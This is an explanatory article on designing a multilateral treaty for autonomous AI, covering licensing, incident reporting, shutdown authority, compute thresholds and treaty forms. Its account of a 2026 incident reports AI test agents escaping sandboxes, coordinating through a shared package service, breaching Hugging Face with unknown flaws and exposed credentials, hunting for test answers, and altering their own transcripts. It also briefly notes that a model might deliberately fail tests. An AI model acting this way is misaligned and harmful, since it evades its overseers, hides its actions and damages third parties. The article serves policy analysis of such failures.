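# Designing a multilateral treaty on autonomous AI: licensing, incident reporting and shutdown authority

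## Autonomous AI systems and the case for rules across borders

A multilateral treaty on autonomous AI would be a binding agreement among several states about artificial intelligence systems that act with little human supervision. As of December 2026, no treaty written for such systems exists. Governments have signed political declarations, which create no legal duty, and researchers have drafted treaty texts that borrow from agreements on other dangerous technologies. Much of the debate concerns how far states should license developers, share incident reports and order systems shut down.

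### Agents, chatbots and frontier models

An autonomous AI system, or AI agent, plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using software tools, with little human supervision. A chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026) makes the same contrast. If someone asks for a cheap flight, a chatbot will explain how to look for one, while an agent can search, compare prices, fill in the forms and pay.

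The same model can power a chatbot or an agent. An agent adds a loop of fairly ordinary software around the model. The model produces text that specifies an action, such as running a command. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then produces the next action. The loop can run for hours or days without anyone approving a step, and an operator can run thousands of copies at once.

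A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the class changes every few months. Agents that run on frontier models are the main concern for a treaty, because they have abilities that existing defences may not be designed to handle, such as finding software flaws nobody knew about. The difference between models and agents also matters legally, because a rule about models applies to a trained file that a company holds, while a rule about agents must also cover the tools and permissions the company grants and the number of copies it runs.

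### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its main public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, along with a longer technical report.

The trouble started in May and June, when OpenAI began training several research models that it did not mean to release. Agents running on these models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that for many tasks had no internet access and no channel to other agents. But the sandboxes drew software packages from a shared internal service. On 12 May an agent left a note in that service asking for a file that it needed for its task but could not reach. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own,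 using the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, relying partly on what others had posted. An internal team saw some of this at the time.

A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. OpenAI reported that the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked credentials and closed the security holes it had found, then restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, and by 8 July the agents had a new one.

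Many of the agents were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents began looking for answers elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might hold them. Between 10 and 13 July, with no person directing the individual steps, they used previously unknown software flaws together with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. This let them run code on 41 of the company's production workers (the processes that handle datasets), copy four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data.

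Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of those had joined the attack, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The board held about 70,000 messages and files. The attack was unnecessary because most of the agents already had the correct answers. They kept going because some had read the published version of the test, which, unlike OpenAI's version, also checks the method.

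Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood its own part in it. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, said it did not know which model was behind it, and said it had gone to law enforcement. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's decisive alert came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor dated the same day, attributes the breach to an AI agent. The public learned that the agent was OpenAI's on 21 July, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed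 its role.

The damage was modest, and OpenAI's customers lost nothing. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models or software, and that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. OpenAI also counted four accounts on four other services that the agents had accessed. They used one as a relay and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

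OpenAI stopped the agents in stages. On 19 and 20 July its staff halted the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 message-board repositories and cut the test environment's outgoing connections. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, even though OpenAI owned the test systems, held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and wanted to shut the model down.

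### Misalignment or negligence

The United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, in August 2025. The panel released its first thematic brief, on the incident, on 21 September 2026. It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that three conditions could produce it: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the people in charge want), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three came together in a real system in the summer of 2026.

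OpenAI's account fits the description fairly well. The agents sought a passing score by any available means, could find uncatalogued flaws, and worked in an environment with a shared service and reduced safeguards.

The panel also found that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. These agents drew attention by crashing a server and tripping alarms, and they left written plans that investigators could read afterwards. The panel warned that later agents may be harder to monitor, better at hiding what they do and able to plan around the safeguards that engineers design today. OpenAI's investigation provides some evidence for this. During a training run that fed into the research model, agents probed the limits of their environment more and more often, and the training reinforced the habit. METR and Redwood Research found that agents had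 worked out how to alter or delete their own transcripts. The panel did not predict severe loss of control or give a probability for it, but it also did not accept that uncertainty as a sign that agents will stay controllable.

Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) rejected the whole framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that technically the system had not failed, because agents with a fixed goal, no legitimate way of reaching it and weak rules should be expected to take harmful shortcuts. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model. They also objected to reading the agents' messages as the notes of a human-like mind, since such text is only a plausible continuation of the training data and the context. They held that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds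 for action, without a contested theory of catastrophe. Salvaggio (2026) had made a similar complaint about the panel's earlier report in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*.

Much of the record supports the critics. OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for the tests, many workloads shared one credential, and staff had seen the message board on 27 June and let the run continue. According to OpenAI's technical report, the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The panel conceded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, and called this the default interpretation. Negligence explains why the agents could get out, but not why hundreds of them, whose tasks were to attack practice targets, attacked a real company. That behaviour needs an explanation whether or not the agents have anything like a mind, and the researchers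 whom Axios cited think that better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat.

The two readings call for different treaties. If the panel is right that current training methods can produce agents like these, every company that uses similar methods runs a similar risk. A treaty would then have to cover systems that companies train and test internally, long before any release, and give somebody the power to stop a training run.

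If the critics are right, companies should be responsible for keeping test environments secure, disclosing failures and paying for damage. Most of that is domestic law. A treaty would have the smaller job of making liability work between countries, by settling which courts hear a claim, what records a developer must hand over and whether one state enforces another's judgments. Even that may be hard. The panel's brief, as quoted by Tucker and colleagues, raises difficult questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for a single firm to cover. Some advocates of accountability also want more than national courts. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that scientific assessment needs a second international pillar beside it.

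Both sides of the disagreement would want someone outside OpenAI to have known about the events of 27 June. The outside review that followed was narrow. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR had made clear that it would answer a specific set of questions and would not conduct a full root-cause investigation.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

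Either kind of agreement would have to go through the ordinary steps of treaty-making. Negotiators agree on a text and adopt it, and governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's duties, but under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. A state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, after obtaining any approval its constitution requires. In the United States, that normally means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The treaty then enters into force, meaning it takes legal effect, usually after a set number of states have ratified it. A state that has consented to a treaty in force is a party to it.

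The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases shows how far apart a treaty's adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force can be. States adopted it in 1997. The United States signed in 1998 but never ratified, so the protocol never bound it. Entry into force required 55 ratifications, including enough industrialised countries to cover 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the protocol met that condition only after Russia ratified. It took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after adoption, whereas frontier AI models change every few months.

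The treaty would also place its duties on states, so a company such as OpenAI would have no direct obligations under it. Each party would have to give these duties effect in domestic law, which in many countries means passing a statute, and name a domestic regulator to apply them. A party that failed to do so could not use its own law as an excuse to the other parties. A state that did not join would have no obligations under the treaty, and the UN General Assembly could not impose them by vote. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, the United Nations can at most be a starting point for enforceable instruments, through ratification or by informing national rules.

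### Three premises and their weak points

Because this process is so slow, the case for a treaty has to show that national law is not enough. In 2024, advisers to the United Nations wrote that states might need an institution with powers of monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious and more concentrated (quoted in Dawn, 2024). The argument that states need one now depends on three claims: that the harm crosses borders, that one state's rules do not reach developers elsewhere, and that competition discourages caution.

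An agent with an internet connection can reach a server abroad about as easily as one in the next building. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) describes three catastrophic risks as global: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Cross-border misuse has probably happened already. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* mentions cyberattacks in late 2025 in which a group, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

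Little actual harm has been documented, though. OpenAI and Hugging Face both have their headquarters in the United States, the known losses were small, and American courts could deal with the whole affair. The Budapest Convention of 2001 already covers cross-border computer crime, but it leaves a gap because its hacking offences require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended a break-in. How much that gap matters depends on how likely severe harm is, and experts disagree about that, as the House of Lords Library noted in a briefing for the British parliament. Someone who thinks severe loss of control is very unlikely can accept that AI harm crosses borders and still want only a small amendment to existing law.

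National law is limited by jurisdiction, so a regulator in Paris cannot inspect a training run in California or Beijing. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes national efforts as multiplying while coordination between countries remains limited and uneven. Strict rules in one country would also do little about models from elsewhere. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon.

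However, frontier AI is concentrated in very few places. The United States has around three quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers, according to UN India's *AI explained*, so American law alone could cover much of the field. Countries without large developers also have some leverage, since they can set conditions on what companies sell in their markets. But the incident shows the limit of that leverage, because a rule about products on sale would not have covered the research model that drove the attack, which OpenAI never meant to sell. The claim therefore holds well for most states but rather poorly for the United States, and the states that would gain most from a treaty may have the least to offer in exchange.

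Competition is the hardest of the three to test. The argument is that a company or state that slows down loses ground to its rivals, so each goes faster than it would if all could agree to slow down. In July, OpenAI said its new controls reduced the speed of its research. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from 80,000 Hours, lists the letter among the responses to the incident. The letter suggests that many employees doubt one firm can slow down alone.

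OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs on its own, with no treaty in existence. A company whose agents break into other firms risks lawsuits and lost customers, so caution can be in its own interest. OpenAI acted only after the break-in, not on 27 June, and its delay held back no other company. But nothing in its published accounts shows that rivalry was behind the June decision, and an on-call team may have misjudged an odd alert. It is plausible on general grounds that competition erodes safety, but this incident adds little evidence for that.

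The treaty's design also depends on the kind of competition between states. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two states would race whatever the other does, because its best result is to outpace a cautious rival. A promise to slow down is then worth little without penalties. In a stag hunt, each would rather go slowly, provided that the other does too, so the two states mostly need a reliable way to check on each other. Governments may not know which situation they are in until they start to negotiate.

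### Powers that a treaty could create

Each of these powers addresses a failure that occurred between May and July. Licensing requires a developer to get permission from an authority before it trains, uses internally or releases certain systems. It is meant to prevent companies from running highly capable agents in environments that nobody independent has examined. Incident reporting is meant to keep a failure in one company or country from recurring in another that never heard of it; Hugging Face spent days investigating an attacker whose developer was one of its customers. Shutdown authority is the legal power to order the shutdown of a system, a training run or a data centre. It is meant to stop harm that would otherwise continue because the people closest to it see no need to intervene, as happened on 27 June. However, an order does not guarantee a complete stop, as shown by the version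 that OpenAI found still running in late July.

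## Which systems and activities the treaty covers

Licensing, incident reporting and shutdown powers depend on a scope clause, the part of a treaty that defines what its duties apply to. Drafters can define scope by how much computation went into a model, what it can do in tests, how freely it acts in use, or the size of its developer or the developer's stock of chips. A narrow clause would leave out dangerous systems, while a broad one would put many harmless projects under international supervision and lead fewer states to sign the treaty.

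### Training compute

Existing law relies heavily on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) points out that neither rule bases any duty on the computation a model uses after training.

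A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so an authority can step in before the model exists. A state can estimate this compute in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed actually used and the length of the run. Or it can use the size of the model and its training data, since training most language models takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (word fragment) of data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 x 10^24 FLOP. If the two estimates disagree, an inspector can ask why. But compute is only a rough proxy for danger.

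The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, proposes much stricter thresholds than the EU's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring by a coalition under a US-Chinese council, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

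The MIRI team deliberately set these thresholds low because nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities appear, and the team thinks a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. The thresholds would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 x 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 x 10^24 FLOP), both of which anyone can already download.

The 16-chip limit makes it slow to reach the upper compute limit but not the lower one. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, so sixteen chips deliver 16 x 10^15 x 0.4 = 6.4 x 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, 10^22 FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP takes about five years. The table repeats the calculation for the EU and US thresholds. It also shows how many chips a developer would need to finish in 90 days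 and what they would cost at MIRI's 2025 price.

| Training compute | Rule that uses this line | Time on 16 H100s | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 18 days | 3 or 4 | $100,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft: prohibition | 5 years | 320 | $10 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 50 years | 3,200 | $100 million |
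| 10^26 FLOP | 2023 US order, no longer in force: reporting | 500 years | 32,000 | $1 billion |

A group with 16 unmonitored chips could not break the ban in any useful time, but it could easily break the approval rule. In a year, its chips would perform about 2 x 10^23 operations, twenty times the level at which the draft requires approval, and no inspector would be there to notice. Using lower numerical precision would roughly double the chips' speed and put the total even further above that level.

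### How thresholds age

The same number of training operations produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the rate of this improvement in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using results from 38 tests, and fitted the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because each family shares one training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

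At that pace, a 10^24 FLOP run two years after the treaty starts would achieve what took 36 times as much compute, or 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP, at the start. To hold capability constant, the parties would have to cut the prohibition threshold to about 2.8 x 10^22 FLOP by then. If they left both of MIRI's thresholds unchanged, a 10^22 FLOP run would match the original 10^24 FLOP run after roughly two years and seven months. Anyone with 16 chips could then train, in 18 days and without permission, a system as capable as those the treaty initially banned. A treaty with compute thresholds therefore needs a quick procedure for revising them.

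The sixfold rate is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave values from 1 to 50, so over two years the compute needed to reach a given capability might not fall at all or might fall 2,500-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations bring little benefit, or even a loss, at small scales and help only as training grows. A rate measured on frontier models therefore probably overstates how fast a threshold at 10^22 becomes outdated. The MIRI draft also restricts research on better algorithms, which would slow this process if states could enforce the restriction. Even so, Scher and colleagues expect models at their limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any such agreement takes effect.

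On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published its internal record of how its models had improved, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish also said that relying on a 10^26 FLOP threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian AI law, but since June it has recommended 10^25.

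David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to that lower figure a few days before the disclosure. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below leading models, which use roughly 10^27 FLOPs, and would burden smaller developers. The comparison fits Claude poorly, since most of the year's Claude models were less than ten times above the proposed threshold, if they were above it at all. His point about cost is stronger, because each tenfold cut in the threshold also cuts the chip cost of the smallest covered run tenfold, so more developers can afford one.

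backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because dangerous training may soon fit on clusters that nobody watches. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. The news certainly weakens a line at 10^26. It does less to one at 10^24, which frontier models probably still exceed by a wide margin.

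### Tested capability

A capability threshold is a tested ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided, that triggers treaty duties. It applies to the dangerous ability however the developer achieved it, so better algorithms do not make the threshold obsolete. A national authority would measure the ability by giving the model set tasks, much as OpenAI did with ExploitGym.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a duty that depends on test results can govern release or use but cannot stop a first dangerous training run. Results also depend on the test conditions. Ho and colleagues note that the prompt, the software around the model and the computation allowed per answer can change a score and often differ from real use. Scores can also be too high or too low because of deliberate behavior. OpenAI's agents searched for the answers to their test, which would have inflated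 their scores, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to fail.

A treaty might set its threshold using a general index of capability instead of a list of separate tests. In the Ho model, the predicted score on a test depends on the gap between the AI model's capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal. An authority could then retire tests that had become too easy without changing the threshold. However, a single number hides specialised skills. Several Claude models did better on a coding test than the index predicted and worse on one that involved images. A model could be excellent at hacking but have a modest overall score, so a treaty concerned with autonomous attacks would still need a test for hacking.

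Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might give earlier warning because developers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so it is an especially poor guide to what agents can do.

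### Autonomy in use

Scope could also depend on what an operator lets a system do: which tools it has, how long it runs between human approvals, what it can change, and how many copies run together. This criterion comes closest to the treaty's subject, autonomy. It would cover a mediocre model with administrator passwords but not a highly capable one that only answers questions.

An operator can turn a chatbot into an agent in an afternoon by connecting it to tools, and can remove an approval step by changing a setting. An authority that judged the system harmless might therefore be wrong a day later. Human approval can also be nominal if one person clicks "yes" several hundred times a day.

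Most of the evidence about autonomy is in companies' own logs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. A state would have to require such figures from every developer and find a way to check them. Cloud companies could help by identifying their customers, but Ansari notes that this is much harder for many small automated requests than for a few long training contracts, and that it raises privacy problems. Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor or control models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state, which is a serious problem for a treaty between states.

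### Size of developer or chip cluster

Money and hardware are easier to count. California legislators introduced a bill in December 2026, SB 27, that applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past twelve months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, think it could meaningfully slow AI development (*Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). A regulator could check spending from audited accounts, and small firms would know at once that the rule did not apply to them.

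A spending test has weaknesses too. A state laboratory may publish no accounts, costs differ between countries, and a company could stay under the limit by dividing its work among affiliates unless the treaty counted them together. The test also leaves out anyone who obtains a powerful model at little cost by stealing or downloading it.

A limit on chip clusters works regardless of who owns them. Clusters are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and a party to the treaty can trace them partly through chip sales. The treaty needs a table for converting other chips into H100-equivalents and a definition of a single cluster. Two groups of 16 chips in neighbouring buildings may count as one cluster if a fast cable joins them. A low limit also affects people who never train a frontier model, such as weather forecasters and hospitals. Under the MIRI draft, they could keep their chips,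 but only in a monitored facility.

### Four hard cases

A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the copy takes 10^23. The copy would need approval under the MIRI draft, but the EU's presumption would not apply to it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run does not reflect all the computation behind such models. Counting the computation used to produce the answers makes little difference. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 x 10^21 FLOP to write 10 billion tokens, which would add only 2 per cent to the copy's total. Counting all of the large model's training would bring in every trivial copy, including models that run on a phone. It is better to test what the copy can do, but someone first has to know that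 it exists.

A swarm raises the opposite difficulty, since no single agent needs to be remarkable. About 1,200 agents used the message board in the OpenAI incident. Training compute is the same whether a company runs one copy of a model or ten thousand, and testing one agent does not show what a group can do by sharing notes. Using more computation to run a model can also replace training. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might require only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts.

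A cluster limit restricts swarms indirectly, because thousands of copies need a lot of chips. But the MIRI draft allows existing models to keep running on monitored chips, so a large swarm of a permitted model could still be lawful. To cover such swarms, a treaty would have to count the agents each operator controls and require testing them as a group.

Regulators can control an open-weight model through its developer only until the weights are released. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and Ansari notes that further training can remove its built-in safeguards. There is also no single party to order to shut it down. The scope clause therefore has to treat publishing weights as a separate activity, with duties that apply before release. These duties would not cover weights already in circulation, such as those of DeepSeek-R1. For those, a state can only regulate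 large computing facilities and prosecute harmful use.

A company's most capable system may be one it uses only internally. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above the company's best released one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A treaty that covered only products on the market would not cover any of the three. The EU AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari finds that nobody has worked out what its duties require in practice. SB 27 is more specific and would bar a very large developer from using a frontier model to automate its own AI research until a set period had passed since the model was last changed.

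Internal systems are also the hardest for outsiders to examine. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's reason was that the details could help competitors. A foreign government would face a stronger version of the same objection.

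No single measure handles all of these cases. Ansari treats compute as a useful first screen that cannot stand alone, and that seems right for a treaty too. An authority can use compute and chip counts to decide where to look before training starts. Tests can extend coverage to a model that reached a dangerous ability with little compute, and operating duties can depend on the number of agents and their permissions. The clause would also have to name training, internal use and release separately. This approach would make the text longer, give states more to argue about, and require a great deal of testing that few national authorities can yet do.

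### The military exemption

Rules for civilian AI usually leave out military use. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence, and the EU AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The reasons are partly legal, since the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its remit and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The EU also considers the laws of war better suited to the use of lethal force than a product safety law. Governments also do not want foreign inspectors to learn what their armed forces can do, and the main military powers would be unlikely to join a treaty without an exemption.

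A military exemption depends on how a system is used, not on the system itself. The treaty could cover a frontier model when a bank runs it but not when an army runs the same model. Yet an agent that escaped from a defence ministry's test environment could reach a civilian company, just as OpenAI's agents did. A full exemption would largely defeat an agreement that prohibits large training runs, because a state could move the run to a military laboratory.

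A narrower version would exempt military uses of AI but keep large training runs and chip clusters under the treaty, whoever owns them. Nuclear safeguards offer a partial precedent. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military purpose such as submarine fuel, but it must tell the agency and may not use the material in a bomb.

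### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons through individual protocols. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Many states hoped that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, would open negotiations on a binding protocol on these weapons.

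Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree on a mandate for a treaty. The parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

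*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account, describes how the text weakened in stages. Early in the week, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the last morning, 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

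Even so, support for binding rules was broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 states in favour, though Jurist makes the weaker claim that the 98 either support such an instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Russia and the United States could not veto that process, but they probably would not join it.

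Even a strong weapons protocol would leave out much military AI. An agent that breaks into foreign networks for an intelligence service, or one that a defence laboratory is still testing, would probably not count as a weapon that selects and engages targets. If the civilian treaty also had a full military exemption, no international rules written for AI would apply to either agent.

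## Framework conventions, detailed treaties and declarations

The weapons talks in Geneva ended with a plan to draft an "instrument" that may or may not be binding. States negotiating on autonomous AI would also have to choose a legal form. Their choice would affect how soon duties begin, how demanding they are, how many states accept them and how easily the parties can change them.

### Four legal forms

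Leaders can sign a political declaration as soon as they agree on the wording, because no parliament has to approve it. Companies can sign too, but a government that later ignores the declaration breaks no law.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Each protocol is a further treaty that states join separately, and in most cases only parties to the convention can join. According to Villalobos and Maas in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a framework convention normally contains objectives, broad commitments such as a duty to take "measures", and standing bodies, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. The commitments are legally binding even though they are vague.

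A single detailed treaty puts all the duties in one text. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, obliged its parties to declare and destroy their stocks and to accept inspections, with no further treaty needed. It now has 193 parties, so a treaty can impose demanding duties and still attract wide membership, but this one took more than a decade to negotiate. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a detailed AI treaty could fix the rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

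The fourth form is a small core agreement, in which the states whose consent matters most settle the terms and others join later. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began roughly this way, with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in 1967. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. But states that join later have to accept terms that others set. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that all other parties must forgo, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

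### What happened with ozone and climate

Governments have used the framework form for several environmental problems, with very different results.

| Subject | Convention adopted | Convention in force | First protocol adopted | First protocol in force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | March 1985 | September 1988 | September 1987 (Montreal) | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
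| Climate | May 1992 | March 1994 | December 1997 (Kyoto) | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
| Biodiversity | June 1992 | December 1993 | January 2000 (Cartagena) | September 2003 | 11 years 3 months |

The ozone convention itself required no cuts in any chemical. Negotiators put those in its Montreal Protocol, which they finished before the convention took effect. The protocol originally required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, which destroy ozone, within about ten years. The parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, they can do so by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the result binds even those that voted against it. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join, and every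 UN member state eventually did.

Nearly every state also joined the climate convention, but its duties were much weaker, and the Kyoto Protocol limited only industrialised countries' emissions. Villalobos and Maas cite research that attributes the long delay in cutting emissions partly to the convention's lack of concrete obligations. The convention's parties have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and a few determined states can usually block a decision.

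The ozone and climate conventions had the same legal form, so something else must explain most of the difference in their speed. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest were developing substitutes they could sell. Officials could also measure CFCs by the tonne. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no safer product to switch to, and nobody has a reliable unit for measuring dangerous capability. An AI convention could easily move as slowly as the climate convention, unless a few leading states already knew which limits they wanted.

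The Montreal Protocol needed only eleven ratifications to enter into force, but those states had to account for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled. This kept the protocol from binding a few small states while the main users stayed out. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on computing power. But about three quarters of the leading capacity is in the United States, so any threshold above roughly 25 per cent would let the United States block the treaty. A condition based only on the number of states would remove that veto, but the treaty might then take effect without the country where most frontier models are made.

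### Singapore's call for a UN convention

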